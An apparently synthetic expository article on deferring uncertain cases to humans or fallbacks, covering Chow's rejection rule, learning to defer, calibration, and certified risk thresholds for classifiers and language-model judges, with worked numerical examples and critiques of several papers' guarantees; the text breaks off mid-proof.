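# Deferring to a human or a fallback when an automated system is not certified as reliable

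## Deferral, coverage and error

Deferral is the practice of passing a case to a person or a backup system instead of acting on an automated output. It suits work in which only a few cases are hard. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) gives the example of content moderation on online platforms, where an algorithm filters out the plainly inappropriate posts and human moderators screen the rest. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (Balsubramani, 2015) compares the choice to that of a general practitioner faced with ambiguous symptoms, who can either risk a wrong diagnosis or refer the patient to a specialist and accept the extra time and expense.

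The fallback is whatever takes over a deferred case. It may be a person, a stronger model, or a simpler controller that engineers have already shown to be safe. Abstention means only that the system declines to answer, regardless of who takes the case next. Software can handle abstention and deferral separately. *GLiDE* (Allahyar, White and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that picks one answer from a list and gives a probability for each. The list can include "I don't know", an option the model learns to use in training. The application that calls the model can also defer any case where the probability of the model's answer falls below a cut-off. Changing the cut-off requires no retraining, and most of the theory of deferral concerns where to set it.

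### Coverage and selective risk

A system with a cut-off has two parts. One produces an answer. The other attaches a confidence score, a number meant to rank answers by how likely they are to be right, and lets the answer through only if the score clears a threshold. Pugnana, Perini and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification*, set out the standard measures of such a system. Coverage is the share of cases that the system handles itself. Selective risk is the average loss on those cases alone, which for plain right-or-wrong answers is their error rate:

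- coverage = cases handled automatically ÷ all cases
- selective risk = errors among the cases handled automatically ÷ cases handled automatically

Suppose a system faces 1,000 cases in four groups: 500 with a 1% chance of error each, 300 with 5%, 150 with 20%, and 50 with 40%. If it handles every case, it makes 5 + 15 + 30 + 20 = 70 errors on average, so its selective risk is 7% at full coverage. Deferring the 40% group leaves 50 errors among 950 cases, or about 5.3% at 95% coverage. Also deferring the 20% group leaves 20 errors among 800 cases, or 2.5% at 80% coverage. If the system keeps only the 1% group, selective risk is 1% at 50% coverage.

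The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage as the threshold changes. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) named this trade-off in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* and adopted the term "selective classification" for what engineers had called classification with a reject option. Selective risk usually falls as coverage falls because, as Balsubramani explains, a classifier abstains where it is unsure, and it would often get those cases wrong if forced to answer.

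That holds only to the extent that the confidence score separates right answers from wrong ones. In the example, selective risk would stay at 7% however many cases went to review if the score were unrelated to correctness, and would fall to zero at 93% coverage if the score picked out exactly the 70 wrong answers. Real scores fall in between. Pugnana and colleagues compared 18 methods for deep neural networks on 44 datasets of images and tables and found that no method was clearly best, with most differences between methods not statistically significant. One popular method, also among the simplest, uses as its score the largest probability that the network's last layer assigns to any possible answer.

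### Chow's rule

The curve shows which combinations of coverage and risk are available. Choosing among them requires specifying how much harm an error does and how much effort a review takes. C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, worked this out in 1957 for machines that read numerals printed in magnetic ink on cheques and other business documents. The machines could reject a character, which then went to a rescan or to manual inspection. Chow returned to the problem in 1970 while at IBM, and *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (Agrawala, 1977) reprinted both papers.

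Let a wrong answer cost *e*, a review *r* and a correct answer *c*, and let *p* be the probability that the system's best answer to a given case is right. Acting on that answer costs (1 − *p*)*e* + *pc* on average. Deferring costs *r*. Acting is therefore no dearer than deferring when

(1 − *p*)*e* + *pc* ≤ *r*, which rearranges to 1 − *p* ≤ (*r* − *c*) ÷ (*e* − *c*).

Chow called the fraction on the right the rejection threshold, *t*. It is the cost of a review on a scale where a correct answer costs 0 and an error costs 1. The total cost is a sum over cases, so choosing the lower-cost action for each case minimizes the total. The derivation assumes that every review costs the same, which is reasonable if the reviewer never errs.

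Now suppose the loss is 100 for an error, 10 for a review and 0 for a correct answer. Then *t* is 0.1, and the system should act whenever its chance of error is at most 10%. It therefore acts on the 1% and 5% groups and sends the other 200 cases to review.

| Groups handled automatically | Coverage | Errors | Selective risk | Reviews | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 100% | 70 | 7.0% | 0 | 7,000 |
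| 1%, 5% and 20% | 95% | 50 | 5.3% | 50 | 5,500 |
| 1% and 5% | 80% | 20 | 2.5% | 200 | 4,000 |
| 1% only | 50% | 5 | 1.0% | 500 | 5,500 |
| None | 0% | 0 | – | 1,000 | 10,000 |

Comparing the cost of each avoided error gives the same answer. Reviewing the 40% group takes 50 reviews and catches 20 errors, so each avoided error costs 25. The cost rises to 50 in the 20% group, 200 in the 5% group and 1,000 in the 1% group. At 200, avoiding an error costs twice as much as the error itself. Chow made the general point in 1970 that rejection is most effective at the start and that removing the last few errors takes an excessive number of rejects. Many rejects are wasted even under the lowest-cost policy, since the system would have answered 150 of the 200 deferred cases correctly.

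Chow's 1957 treatment is more general than a single threshold. It allows a different loss for each kind of mistake, since reading a four as an asterisk may matter less than reading it as a nine, and the system takes the action, including rejection, with the lowest expected loss. When all errors have equal loss and there are only two possible answers, the more probable answer always has a probability of at least one half. The system should therefore never defer if the loss from a review is more than half the loss from an error.

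The rule also works without exact probabilities, as long as the method places cases on the correct side of the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that only the side matters. If the threshold is a probability of 0.8, answers at 0.88 and 0.96 are treated the same.

### Average error and error on the last case accepted

Selective risk is an average, whereas Chow's threshold applies to each case separately. In the example, selective risk at 95% coverage is 5.3%, which might look acceptable even though the last 150 cases the system accepted each have a one-in-five chance of being wrong. The 500 very safe cases bring the average down.

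Chow's 1970 paper, in Agrawala's volume, gives the exact relation. Chow's error rate counts errors as a share of all cases, including deferred ones, so the policy above with 80% coverage has an error rate of 2% and a selective risk of 2.5%. On a plot of that error rate against the share of cases rejected, the steepness of the curve at any point equals *t*, the chance of error on the marginal case. When coverage rises from 80% to 95%, the reject rate falls by 15 points and the error rate rises by 3, a slope of 0.2, which is the error probability of the newly accepted cases. Chow also proved that *t*, which limits the chance of error on every accepted case, is an upper bound on the average error. A limit on the average, however, still allows a much higher chance of error on individual cases.

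Measured data show the same gap. Allahyar and colleagues report their model's accuracy at several cut-offs, on a sample from a benchmark whose maintainers score the models themselves. The last column below follows from their figures by subtraction. At a cut-off of 0.8, the model keeps 67.9 of every 100 answers, of which about 3.4 are wrong. At 0.9, it keeps 56.0, of which about 1.5 are wrong. So about 1.9 of the 11.9 answers between the two cut-offs are wrong, or 16%.

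| Lowest confidence accepted | Coverage | Selective risk | Error among the answers just added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 56.0% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| 0.8 | 67.9% | 5.0% | about 16% |
| 0.7 | 76.1% | 8.0% | about 33% |
| 0.6 | 82.9% | 10.5% | about 38% |
| 0.5 | 90.8% | 13.8% | about 48% |
| No cut-off | 100% | 18.5% | about 65% |

Lowering the cut-off from 0.9 to 0.8 raises selective risk from 2.6% to 5.0%. About one in six of the additional answers accepted is wrong.

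This matters because many organisations cannot put a price on an error or a review, and cap selective risk instead. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) describes this approach as the bounded-improvement model, which maximises coverage while keeping selective risk at or below a target. (Another version minimises risk subject to a minimum coverage, which suits an organisation with a fixed number of reviewers.) In the four-group example, a 5% cap accepts far more high-risk cases than Chow's 10% threshold, even though it sounds stricter. The 1% and 5% groups average only 2.5%, which leaves room under the cap for 133 of the 150 cases in the 20% group. The total cost is about 5,330, against 4,000 under Chow's rule. The optimisation is working correctly, but capping average risk is a different objective from minimising cost, so anyone who adopts a cap should also look at the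 marginal cases.

### Learning to defer

A fixed review cost does not reflect that people are better at some cases than others, and that cases that are hard for a machine may also be hard for a person. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, proposed learning to defer, in which the decision to hand over a case depends on the likely performance of both parties. They give the example of a melanoma detector that does badly on non-pigmented tumours. Its uncertainty is a reason to defer those cases, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the detector should answer anyway. Where the doctor is especially good, the detector should defer more readily than its own confidence would suggest.

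Madras, Pitassi and Zemel make a small mathematical change to the older objective, which adds a constant penalty for every rejection. They replace the constant with the person's actual loss on that case, and prove that the two objectives coincide when the person's loss is the same on every case. Chow's setting is therefore the special case of a uniformly good or uniformly bad reviewer. In their experiments, deferring models improved the accuracy or fairness of the combined system even when the decision-maker was inconsistent or biased. The decision-makers were simulated because real records of such decisions are hard to get, so the results are better evidence for the method than for any forecast about actual doctors or judges.

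Mozannar and Sontag state that, when all errors count equally and consulting the person adds no loss, the best possible rule is to defer a case when the person is at least as likely to be right as the system's best answer. One way a person can beat even an ideal classifier is by having information that the system lacks, such as a patient's history. The rule can easily be extended to include a loss for each consultation. In the example of the four groups, where an error counts as a loss of 100 and a review as a loss of 10, suppose that the reviewer errs on 5% of the 20% group but on half of the 40% group. Deferring a case from the 20% group gives an average loss of 10 + 5 = 15, against 20 for automation, so those cases should still go to review. Deferring a case from the 40% group now gives 10 + 50 = 60, against 40 for automation, so the system should keep those cases even though it is least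 reliable on them.

Mozannar and Sontag train the classifier and the deferral decision together. They show that the more obvious method, training a classifier as usual, separately estimating how often the expert is right, and comparing the two, can fail. Their illustration has a larger and a smaller subpopulation, an expert who classifies the larger one perfectly, and a classifier that can only draw a straight boundary. A boundary fitted to everyone is likely to suit neither subpopulation, but the system does as well as any could if the boundary is fitted only to the smaller one and the expert handles the larger. Their joint method treats "defer" as one more label, which earns credit whenever the expert's answer was correct. This requires training examples that include the expert's own decision as well as the true answer.

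### Scores that are not probabilities

All these rules assume that the probabilities of error are known, but in practice a system has only a score. Chow acknowledged in 1957 that a realistic estimate of the noise in printed characters is usually hard to obtain, and *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls exact knowledge of the probabilities impossible in practice. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes using a separate threshold for each class.

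A probability is calibrated if it matches observed frequency. Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, apply this to the human expert, who should be correct in about 70 out of 100 cases where the system gives the expert a 70% chance of being correct. They found that Mozannar and Sontag's method can fail this test even though, in theory, its best solution makes the right deferral decisions. On a standard set of small photographs, with a simulated expert, the implied probability that the expert was correct was above 1 for 39.4% of the test cases. Such scores may still sort cases correctly, but they can't be used as estimates of risk.

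Calibration also varies between systems and subjects. The model that Allahyar and colleagues built has an average gap of 2.0 points between confidence and accuracy, the smallest among the ten highest-ranked models on its benchmark. The other nine are overconfident by 2.5 to 10.5 points. Even the best of them has a gap of 1.8 points on language tasks and 7.5 on knowledge questions. In the table above, about 33% of answers with confidence between 0.7 and 0.8 are wrong; if the scores were calibrated, 20% to 30% would be.

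To see the effect of such a gap in the four groups, suppose the scores are right except that the 20% group, like the 5% group, gets a score of 0.95. Chow's rule now accepts all 950 cases outside the 40% group, and the cost rises from 4,000 to 5,500. The operator, adding up the scores, expects a selective risk of 2.9%, but the true figure is 5.3%. In his 1970 paper, Chow recommends this kind of calculation because it gives the error rate from the pattern of rejections without anyone having to check an answer, but it depends entirely on the probabilities being correct. No threshold can separate the two groups, because they have the same score. If the 20% group had scored 0.93, the scores would still have been wrong but in the right order, and a threshold of 0.94 would have restored the lowest-cost policy.

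Finding that threshold requires a calibration set of labelled cases, kept out of training, to measure how often the system errs. The measured rate depends partly on chance. If the true error rate among accepted cases is 5%, a sample of 100 of them will contain two errors or fewer about 12% of the time, and an operator who sets the threshold by the observed rate will then believe the error rate is less than half its true value. A certified threshold comes from a procedure proven, under stated assumptions, to have at most a probability δ of approving a threshold whose selective risk exceeds a target α. The proof does not require calibrated scores, but it does require labelled cases that resemble the ones met in use. It bounds the average error rate among accepted cases, but not the chance of error on any particular one.

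## Language models as judges: certified and uncertified thresholds compared

Developers often use one language model to judge the output of another. Given a question and two answers, the judge predicts which answer people would prefer, which is far cheaper than asking people about a million pairs. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) add a confidence threshold to such a judge. The system accepts the judge's verdict if its confidence score is high enough and otherwise sends the case to a stronger, more expensive model. If the last model's score is also too low, the system abstains. An error is a verdict that differs from the choice of most human annotators, so a target risk of 10% means 90% agreement with that majority on the pairs the system judges.

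Jung and colleagues set the threshold in three ways: by taking the judge's confidence at face value, by matching the error rate observed on a calibration set, and by using a certificate. They ran all three on the same data and counted how often each met its target.

### The certificate for a single threshold

Start with one threshold, fixed before anyone looks at the calibration set. Run the judge on the calibration cases, keep the *n* cases whose confidence clears the threshold, and count the *k* errors among them. If the calibration cases are independent draws from the same source as the cases met in use, each accepted case has the same unknown probability *R* of being wrong. *R* is the selective risk, and the number of errors follows a binomial distribution:

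P(*k* or fewer errors) = Σ C(*n*, *j*) *R*ʲ (1 − *R*)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over *j* = 0, 1, …, *k*

where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* cases out of *n*. This probability falls as *R* rises. The Clopper–Pearson upper bound, which goes back to a 1934 paper by the two statisticians of that name, is the value of *R* at which the probability has dropped to δ. The procedure approves the threshold if the bound is at or below α, and rejects it otherwise.

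A bad threshold, meaning one whose true risk exceeds α, can pass only if the bound computed from the calibration set falls below that true risk. The probability of drawing such a calibration set, and therefore of approving a bad threshold, is at most δ, whichever model is judging and however poor its confidence score.

Suppose that 100 calibration cases clear the threshold, 3 of them are wrong, and δ is 5%. The observed error rate of 3% is below a 5% target, but if the true risk were 5%, three or fewer errors would still occur in about 26% of samples. That probability drops to 5% only when the true risk is about 7.6%, which is the 95% upper bound. The threshold fails because this bound is above the 5% target.

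With no errors at all the formula reduces to (1 − α)ⁿ ≤ δ. For a 5% target, 0.95ⁿ first falls below 0.05 at *n* = 59. Each error found raises the number of cases needed:

| Errors among accepted cases | Accepted cases needed to certify 5% | Observed error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 0% |
| 1 | 93 | 1.1% |
| 2 | 124 | 1.6% |
| 3 | 153 | 2.0% |

These are accepted cases. If the threshold accepts half of what it sees, the calibration set has to be about twice as large.

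Some papers replace the exact bound with Hoeffding's inequality, a simpler bound that adds √(ln(1/δ) ÷ 2*n*) to the observed error rate. It is valid but much looser when errors are rare. Three errors in 100 cases give a bound of 15.2% instead of 7.6%, and certifying an error rate of at most 5% when no errors are observed takes 600 cases instead of 59.

Both bounds require independent cases, but cases are often not independent when a dataset has several answers to the same problem. *Risk-Controlled Selective LLM Answering by Pricing Label-Free Checks* (2026) reports a pool with 4.74 answers per problem and a correlation of 0.45 between errors on the same problem. The usual formula for clustered samples gives a design effect of 1 + 3.74 × 0.45 ≈ 2.7, so 100 such answers carry about as much information as 37 independent ones. Keeping only one answer per problem avoids this dependence but makes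 the sample smaller.

### Searching for a threshold

In practice, the operator tests many thresholds on the same data to find the most lenient one that passes. Each test has its own chance of approving a threshold that is too risky. If 20 thresholds were all too risky and their tests were independent, each with a 5% chance of error (δ = 5%), at least one would pass in 64% of calibration sets. The real figure is lower because neighbouring thresholds accept nearly the same cases, but it can still be well above 5%.

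The simplest correction is the union bound, or Bonferroni correction. The chance that at least one of *N* tests goes wrong is at most the sum of their separate chances, so testing each threshold at δ ÷ *N* keeps the total at or below δ. The operator may then choose any threshold that passes. The number of accepted cases needed grows slowly with the number of thresholds. With no errors and a 5% target, one threshold needs 59 accepted cases, 20 thresholds need 117, 100 need 149 and 1,000 need 194.

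In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) brought this kind of certificate to deep networks under the name "selection with guaranteed risk". Their algorithm sorts the calibration cases by confidence and runs a binary search for the most lenient threshold that passes. With 5,000 cases the search takes 13 steps, so they divide δ by 13 rather than 5,000. Their proof treats the 13 thresholds as fixed, although each one depends on the results of earlier steps.

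On small photographs from the CIFAR-10 benchmark, with δ = 0.001, they report a guaranteed error rate of 1% at 78.6% coverage. But their reported bounds are tighter than their formula gives. For the 2% target, 1.60% of about 4,240 accepted calibration cases were wrong. The exact bound at δ = 0.001 is about 2.3% for a single threshold, and 2.5% after dividing δ by 13, whereas they report 1.99%. The classifier met the target on held-out photographs, with an error rate of 1.49%, but the calibration results don't support a 2% guarantee at δ = 0.001.

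*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022), first circulated in 2021, generalized the search for a threshold. For each candidate threshold, it tests the hypothesis that the risk exceeds α. The p-value, computed from the calibration data, is here the probability of seeing this few errors or fewer if the risk were exactly α. Rejecting the hypothesis approves the threshold, and with the exact binomial test this happens exactly when the Clopper–Pearson bound is at or below α. Choosing a threshold then becomes a standard problem of testing many hypotheses at once, for which statisticians already had better tools than the union bound.

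One of these tools, fixed-sequence testing, orders the thresholds from strict to lenient before looking at the calibration data, tests each in turn at the full level δ, and stops at the first failure. To approve any threshold that is too risky, the procedure must approve the first such threshold in the order, which happens with probability at most δ. So δ doesn't need to be divided among the tests, however many thresholds there are.

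The proof works for any threshold order chosen in advance, even if selective risk doesn't rise steadily as the threshold loosens. When risk does rise steadily, strict-to-lenient is a good order because the thresholds most likely to pass come first.

An early failure ends the search, even if later thresholds would have passed. This is a danger with the strictest thresholds, which accept few cases. A threshold that accepts 40 cases cannot be certified for a 5% error target at δ = 5%, even if all 40 are right. In an image-classification example with a 15% error target and δ = 10%, Angelopoulos and colleagues drop every threshold that accepts fewer than 25 calibration cases. With 25 cases, a threshold can pass with one error.

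A compromise is to start at several points along the line and divide δ by the number of starting points. *I-CALM* (2026), a method for getting language models to abstain when unsure, includes both this version and the plain union bound. The union bound lets the operator choose from the whole grid of thresholds, but it wastes much of δ when neighbouring thresholds accept almost the same cases.

The choice of correction can decide whether any policy is certified. *Risk-Controlled Selective LLM Answering by Pricing Label-Free Checks* compared corrections on 300 small calibration sets with one answer per problem. The union bound certified no policy on any set. Testing policies in an order fixed in advance certified a policy on 23 sets with one order and 22 with another. Even then, more than nine in ten sets had too little data to certify any policy.

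Using calibration scores themselves as candidate thresholds, such as the 100th highest, adds another complication. *Certified by Abstention* (2026), which deals with models that check chains of reasoning, handles this exactly. Its test leaves out the case that set the threshold and counts errors only among the 99 cases above it. Given the value of the 100th score, those 99 behave like independent draws from the accepted cases, so the binomial bound applies. The method fixes the list of ranks in advance and divides δ among them.

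### The summary-judging experiment

Jung and colleagues use fixed-sequence testing, starting from a threshold such as 0.999 and moving down. They use three judges in sequence: Mistral-7B, a small open model, then OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo. Each judge gets its own threshold and a third of δ. They calibrate the second judge only on cases that the first passed on, and the third only on cases that both passed on. The risk of the whole cascade is a weighted average of the three judges' risks, so it stays at or below α if all three do. By the union bound, that happens with probability at least 1 − δ.

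This argument treats the earlier judges' thresholds as fixed when analyzing the later ones, although all the thresholds are set using the same calibration cases. The experiments suggest the effect is small.

Jung and colleagues also introduce a new confidence score. They show the judge a few past choices by one human annotator, have it predict that person's verdict on a new pair, repeat this for up to five annotators, and average the probabilities. On summaries, the average gap between GPT-4-turbo's confidence and its accuracy was 3.9 points with this score, compared with 19.6 with the model's ordinary probabilities. The new score lets the system accept more cases before it reaches the target risk.

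The main experiment used pairs of short summaries of online posts, each with verdicts from several people. The target was 90% agreement with δ = 0.1. Jung and colleagues drew 500 calibration cases at random, set the thresholds, measured agreement on the remaining cases, and repeated this 1,000 times. They ran similar tests with lower targets on two sets of chatbot answers, Chat Arena and Auto-J. Each cell below gives the coverage, then the share of runs that met the target.

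| How the threshold is set | Summaries, 90% target | Chat Arena, 85% target | Auto-J, 80% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 judges everything | 100%; 0.0% | 100%; 0.0% | 100%; 0.0% |
| GPT-4's confidence at face value | 89.6%; 42.0% | 95.2%; 0.1% | 72.0%; 2.4% |
| GPT-4, matching the observed error rate | 57.7%; 47.5% | 60.9%; 54.4% | 42.9%; 56.5% |
| Certified cascade | 55.7%; 90.8% | 63.2%; 91.0% | 42.6%; 90.2% |

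Setting the threshold at 0.9 for a 90% target treats the model's confidence scores as calibrated probabilities. On the chatbot data, this threshold almost never met the target because the model was overconfident.

The 42.0% success rate on summaries looks too high for a coverage of 89.6%. A judge that accepts 89.6% of pairs and is right on 90% of those must be right on at least 80.6% of all pairs, but elsewhere in the paper GPT-4-turbo's accuracy on this dataset is between 76.0% and 78.8%. The two chatbot datasets are therefore a better guide to how this rule performs.

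Matching the observed error rate fails about half the time because the rule picks the most lenient threshold whose observed error on the calibration set is just under 10%. The true risk at that threshold is close to 10%, and about as likely to be above it as below. At 57.7% coverage, the error rate is measured on about 288 of the 500 calibration cases, so an observed rate of 10% has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points. The search makes failure slightly more likely, because it favours thresholds that happened to look good on this sample. *SCOPE* (2026), a later method for pairwise judging, gives the same warning about thresholds tuned on validation data.

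The certificate includes a margin for this. For a single threshold at δ = 0.1, a set of 288 accepted cases would pass only with 21 or fewer errors, an observed error rate of at most 7.3%. The margin seems to reduce coverage only slightly here, 55.7% against 57.7%, but one row uses a single judge and the other uses three, so the comparison doesn't isolate the margin's effect.

The certified cascade met its target in slightly more than 90% of runs on all three datasets, closely matching the 90% guarantee for δ = 0.1. This is not an exact test of the guarantee, because the runs reuse the same pool of cases and each one measures agreement on a finite test set, whereas the proof concerns the true risk. The cascade also met its targets in over 90% of runs when the calibration and test answers came from different chatbots, a mismatch that the proof does not cover.

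All three judges date from 2023 and are several generations old, so the coverage figures are weak evidence of what a current model could achieve. The certificate does not depend on the model. Jung and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with an open model, Mixtral-8×7B, and lowered the Chat Arena target to 80%. Agreement met the target in 90.8% of runs, and coverage was 68.3%, compared with 77.6% for the cascade that included GPT-4.

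Whether the cascade saves money depends on how many annotators its confidence score simulates. On Chat Arena at the 85% target, GPT-4 made only 17.5% of the accepted judgments. But simulating five annotators takes five calls per judgment, and the cascade then cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4 once about every pair. With one simulated annotator, it cost about two thirds as much as that GPT-4 baseline, and coverage fell only from 63.2% to 60.9%.

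The certificate does not cover the deferred cases. In the summary experiment, 44.3% of pairs received no verdict from any judge. A person could judge them, but people tend to disagree more on deferred pairs. On Chat Arena with a 90% target, an average of 81.5% of annotators sided with the majority on the pairs that the cascade deferred, compared with 90.2% on those it judged. A single reviewer's verdict would therefore differ from the majority's more often on deferred pairs.

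The certificate also covers only choices between two answers. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) points out that all existing guarantees for model judges share this limit, and that the number of possible verdicts grows as more answers are compared.

### Question answering in 2025 and 2026

Several recent papers use the same certificate to decide whether a model should answer a question at all. They differ mainly in how they handle the search for a threshold.

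Wang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *COIN*, choose the most lenient threshold such that the exact bound is at most α at that threshold and at every stricter one. They argue that this rule needs no Bonferroni correction because risk tends to rise as the threshold loosens. The fixed-sequence argument is a better justification, since the rule amounts to testing thresholds from strict to lenient and stopping at the first failure. Read literally, though, the rule could never select a threshold, because the strictest thresholds accept at most one case and so cannot pass. Anyone who uses it has to fix a starting threshold without looking at the labels.

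Wang and colleagues tested the method with δ = 0.05 on 100 random splits of each dataset. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice dataset, the open model Qwen2.5-14B kept 85% of its correct answers at a 15% error target. That was 36 percentage points more than with conformal alignment, an earlier method that controls error on average. The paper reports the mean and standard deviation of the test error, which show that the average stayed below the target but not what share of runs exceeded it, which is the share that a guarantee with δ = 0.05 limits.

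On the same dataset, the looser Hoeffding bound often kept more correct answers than the exact bound. For the model Vicuna-13B at a 25% error target, it kept 92%, 13 points more than the exact bound. This is surprising because a looser bound can only make the threshold stricter, so it should keep fewer. The likely explanation is the scoring, which gives a run zero whenever its test error exceeds the target. The exact bound leaves less room below the target, so more of its runs go slightly over on a finite test set and score zero.

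Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, prove their guarantee with a union bound over *K* thresholds chosen in advance, each tested at δ ÷ *K*. Their printed algorithm instead tests every calibration score as a candidate threshold at the full δ, continues after a failure, and keeps the most lenient threshold that passes. They describe this as fixed-sequence testing, but that argument requires stopping at the first failure, so neither it nor the union bound covers the algorithm as printed.

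The measured error rates are still mostly good. On CommonsenseQA with a 10% target and the exact bound, Qwen2.5-14B answered 86.5% of questions with an average error of 9.2%. The choice of bound matters a lot for strict targets. At a 5% target on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the Hoeffding bound certified no threshold in any of 100 splits for six of the seven models. The exact bound certified one in every split for four of the seven, and in 96 splits for a fifth.

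Vicuna-13B was harder to certify on CommonsenseQA at the 5% target, where the exact bound found no acceptable threshold in 86 of 100 splits. In the other 14, the test error averaged 5.5%, above the target. The uncorrected search may partly explain this, but a fully valid certificate can produce the same pattern, because the failure probability δ limits the share of all calibration sets that lead to a bad approval, not the share of approvals that are bad. If a model cannot truly meet the target at any threshold, every approval is a mistake, however rare approvals are. This matters for an operator who gets one approval after trying several models or scores.

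*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) describes a judge that decides whether answers to factual questions are correct. The judge first relies on its own knowledge. If it is unsure, it searches the web and tries again, and if it is still unsure, it abstains. Each attempt has its own threshold. On TriviaQA at a 20% target, the judge Qwen3-14B accepted about 45% of cases without a search.

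Badshah and colleagues' proof covers any fixed pair of thresholds. Their main method searches all pairs of observed scores for the one with the highest coverage, without any correction, so the proof does not apply to the pair it selects. They separately report a version with a Bonferroni correction. Even with a million pairs, from 1,000 values of each score, a pair with no errors would need only 76 accepted cases at a 20% target and δ = 0.05, compared with 14 without the correction. The method marks cases that remain uncertain after the web search for human review, but Badshah and colleagues did not carry out that review.

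### Average guarantees and high-probability guarantees

The certificates described so far limit the chance that the calibration set yields a threshold with a risk above α. Another family of methods guarantees only that the error is at most α on average over all the calibration sets that might have been drawn.

The difference matters because an operator normally has just one calibration set. Suppose a procedure produces a threshold with a selective risk of 4% on half of all calibration sets and 16% on the other half, with the same coverage each time. It meets a 10% target on average, yet the operator has an even chance of running a system with a 16% error rate. A high-probability guarantee with δ = 0.1 rules this out. But it would allow a procedure that gives 8% on nine sets in ten and 50% on the tenth, which averages 12.2% and misses the average target, so neither kind of guarantee implies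 the other.

Many average guarantees come from conformal prediction, a family of methods that return a set of candidate answers guaranteed to contain the right one at a stated rate. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) extends this guarantee to losses other than missing the right answer. It requires the loss on each case to move in only one direction as the threshold changes. The paper proves that without this condition, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to the worst possible value, whatever the target.

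The standard conformal proof requires a loss that never rises as the acceptance threshold tightens, and selective risk, the error rate among accepted answers, does not meet this condition. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (Lin and Dong, 2026) shows why with a scoring rule. For a 15% target, each accepted wrong answer scores +0.85, each accepted correct answer −0.15, and each deferred answer 0, so selective risk is at or below 15% exactly when the total is zero or less. Tightening the threshold to defer one more answer lowers the total if that answer was wrong and raises it if it was correct.

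Lin and Dong use an asymptotic guarantee, which holds in the limit as the calibration set grows. At the 15% error target, their method averaged 14.3% error on questions about conversations, accepting 46.2% of answers, and 13.8% on medical multiple-choice questions, accepting 58.7%. Those acceptance rates were about 6 and 7 percentage points higher than with a method based on Hoeffding's inequality. Part of the gain comes from the weaker guarantee, and the averages do not show how many individual calibration sets led to an error above 15%.

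Other work in 2026 recovers guarantees for finite samples. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) proves average guarantees for a wider class of procedures and applies them to images that a classifier may decline to label. Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, show that when a procedure searches a grid of *m* thresholds with *n* calibration cases, the average risk can exceed the target by an amount that grows like √(log *m* ÷ *n*). Going from 100 thresholds to 10,000 therefore multiplies this excess by only about 1.4, and using four times as many calibration cases would halve it.

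In *Selective Conformal Risk Control*, Xu, Guo and Wei (2026) offer both an average and a high-probability guarantee for a system that first decides whether to accept a case and then returns a set of candidate answers. The average version has to recompute its acceptance threshold for every new case. The high-probability version sets both thresholds once and reuses them, but returns slightly larger sets. With a 10% risk target on CIFAR-10, its measured risk was 9.5% at δ = 0.01 and 9.6% at δ = 0.1, so the stronger guarantee made it only slightly more conservative with about 10,000 calibration images. They also describe an extra search for acceptance thresholds that give smaller sets, but state that their main theorem does not cover its result.

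## Language models that state their own confidence

Many language model interfaces return only text, so the operator cannot see the model's internal probabilities. The easiest confidence score to obtain is then a number that the model writes next to its answer. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) tested whether such a number can support a certified threshold.

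Shen ran eleven open models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families on a laptop, ranging from 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. Each model answered multiple-choice questions with a letter and a confidence score out of 100. The questions came from ARC-Challenge, which covers grade-school science, and TruthfulQA, whose questions are written so that common misconceptions lead to a wrong answer. Shen used 200 questions from each set for calibration and the rest for testing, 1,271 from ARC-Challenge and 617 from TruthfulQA. Running every model on both sets gave 22 model-task pairs.

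In the version of TruthfulQA that Shen started from, the right answer always came first, so a program that always chose A would have scored 100%. Shen shuffled the options before running any model, which cut that program's score to 24.8%.

The stated confidence scores were poor indicators of which answers were right. The median confidence was between 80 and 100 for every pair, although accuracy ranged from 22% to 92%. Larger models were better calibrated only because their accuracy was closer to their stated confidence, which hardly changed with size. Shen also measured how well the scores rank answers, using the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. The 22 pairs fell between 0.47 and 0.66 on this measure, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Gemma3-12B answered 89.2% of the ARC questions correctly, but its ranking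 measure was 0.509, so its confidence was almost no help in finding its mistakes.

### Why rescaling leaves the curve unchanged

The operator can try to correct overconfidence by measuring how often answers at each stated confidence level are right, then replacing the stated number with the measured one. Two common methods adjust the log-odds of the confidence *c*, which are ln(*c* ÷ (1 − *c*)). Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a positive constant. Platt scaling multiplies them by one constant and adds another.

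Temperature scaling is strictly increasing: if one answer has a higher raw score than another, it also has a higher rescaled score. Platt scaling is too when its multiplier is positive, as it was for all 22 pairs. Shen proves that no strictly increasing function *g* can change the risk-coverage curve. The proof takes four steps:

1. Choose any threshold τ on the raw scores. The system accepts the answers with *c* ≥ τ.
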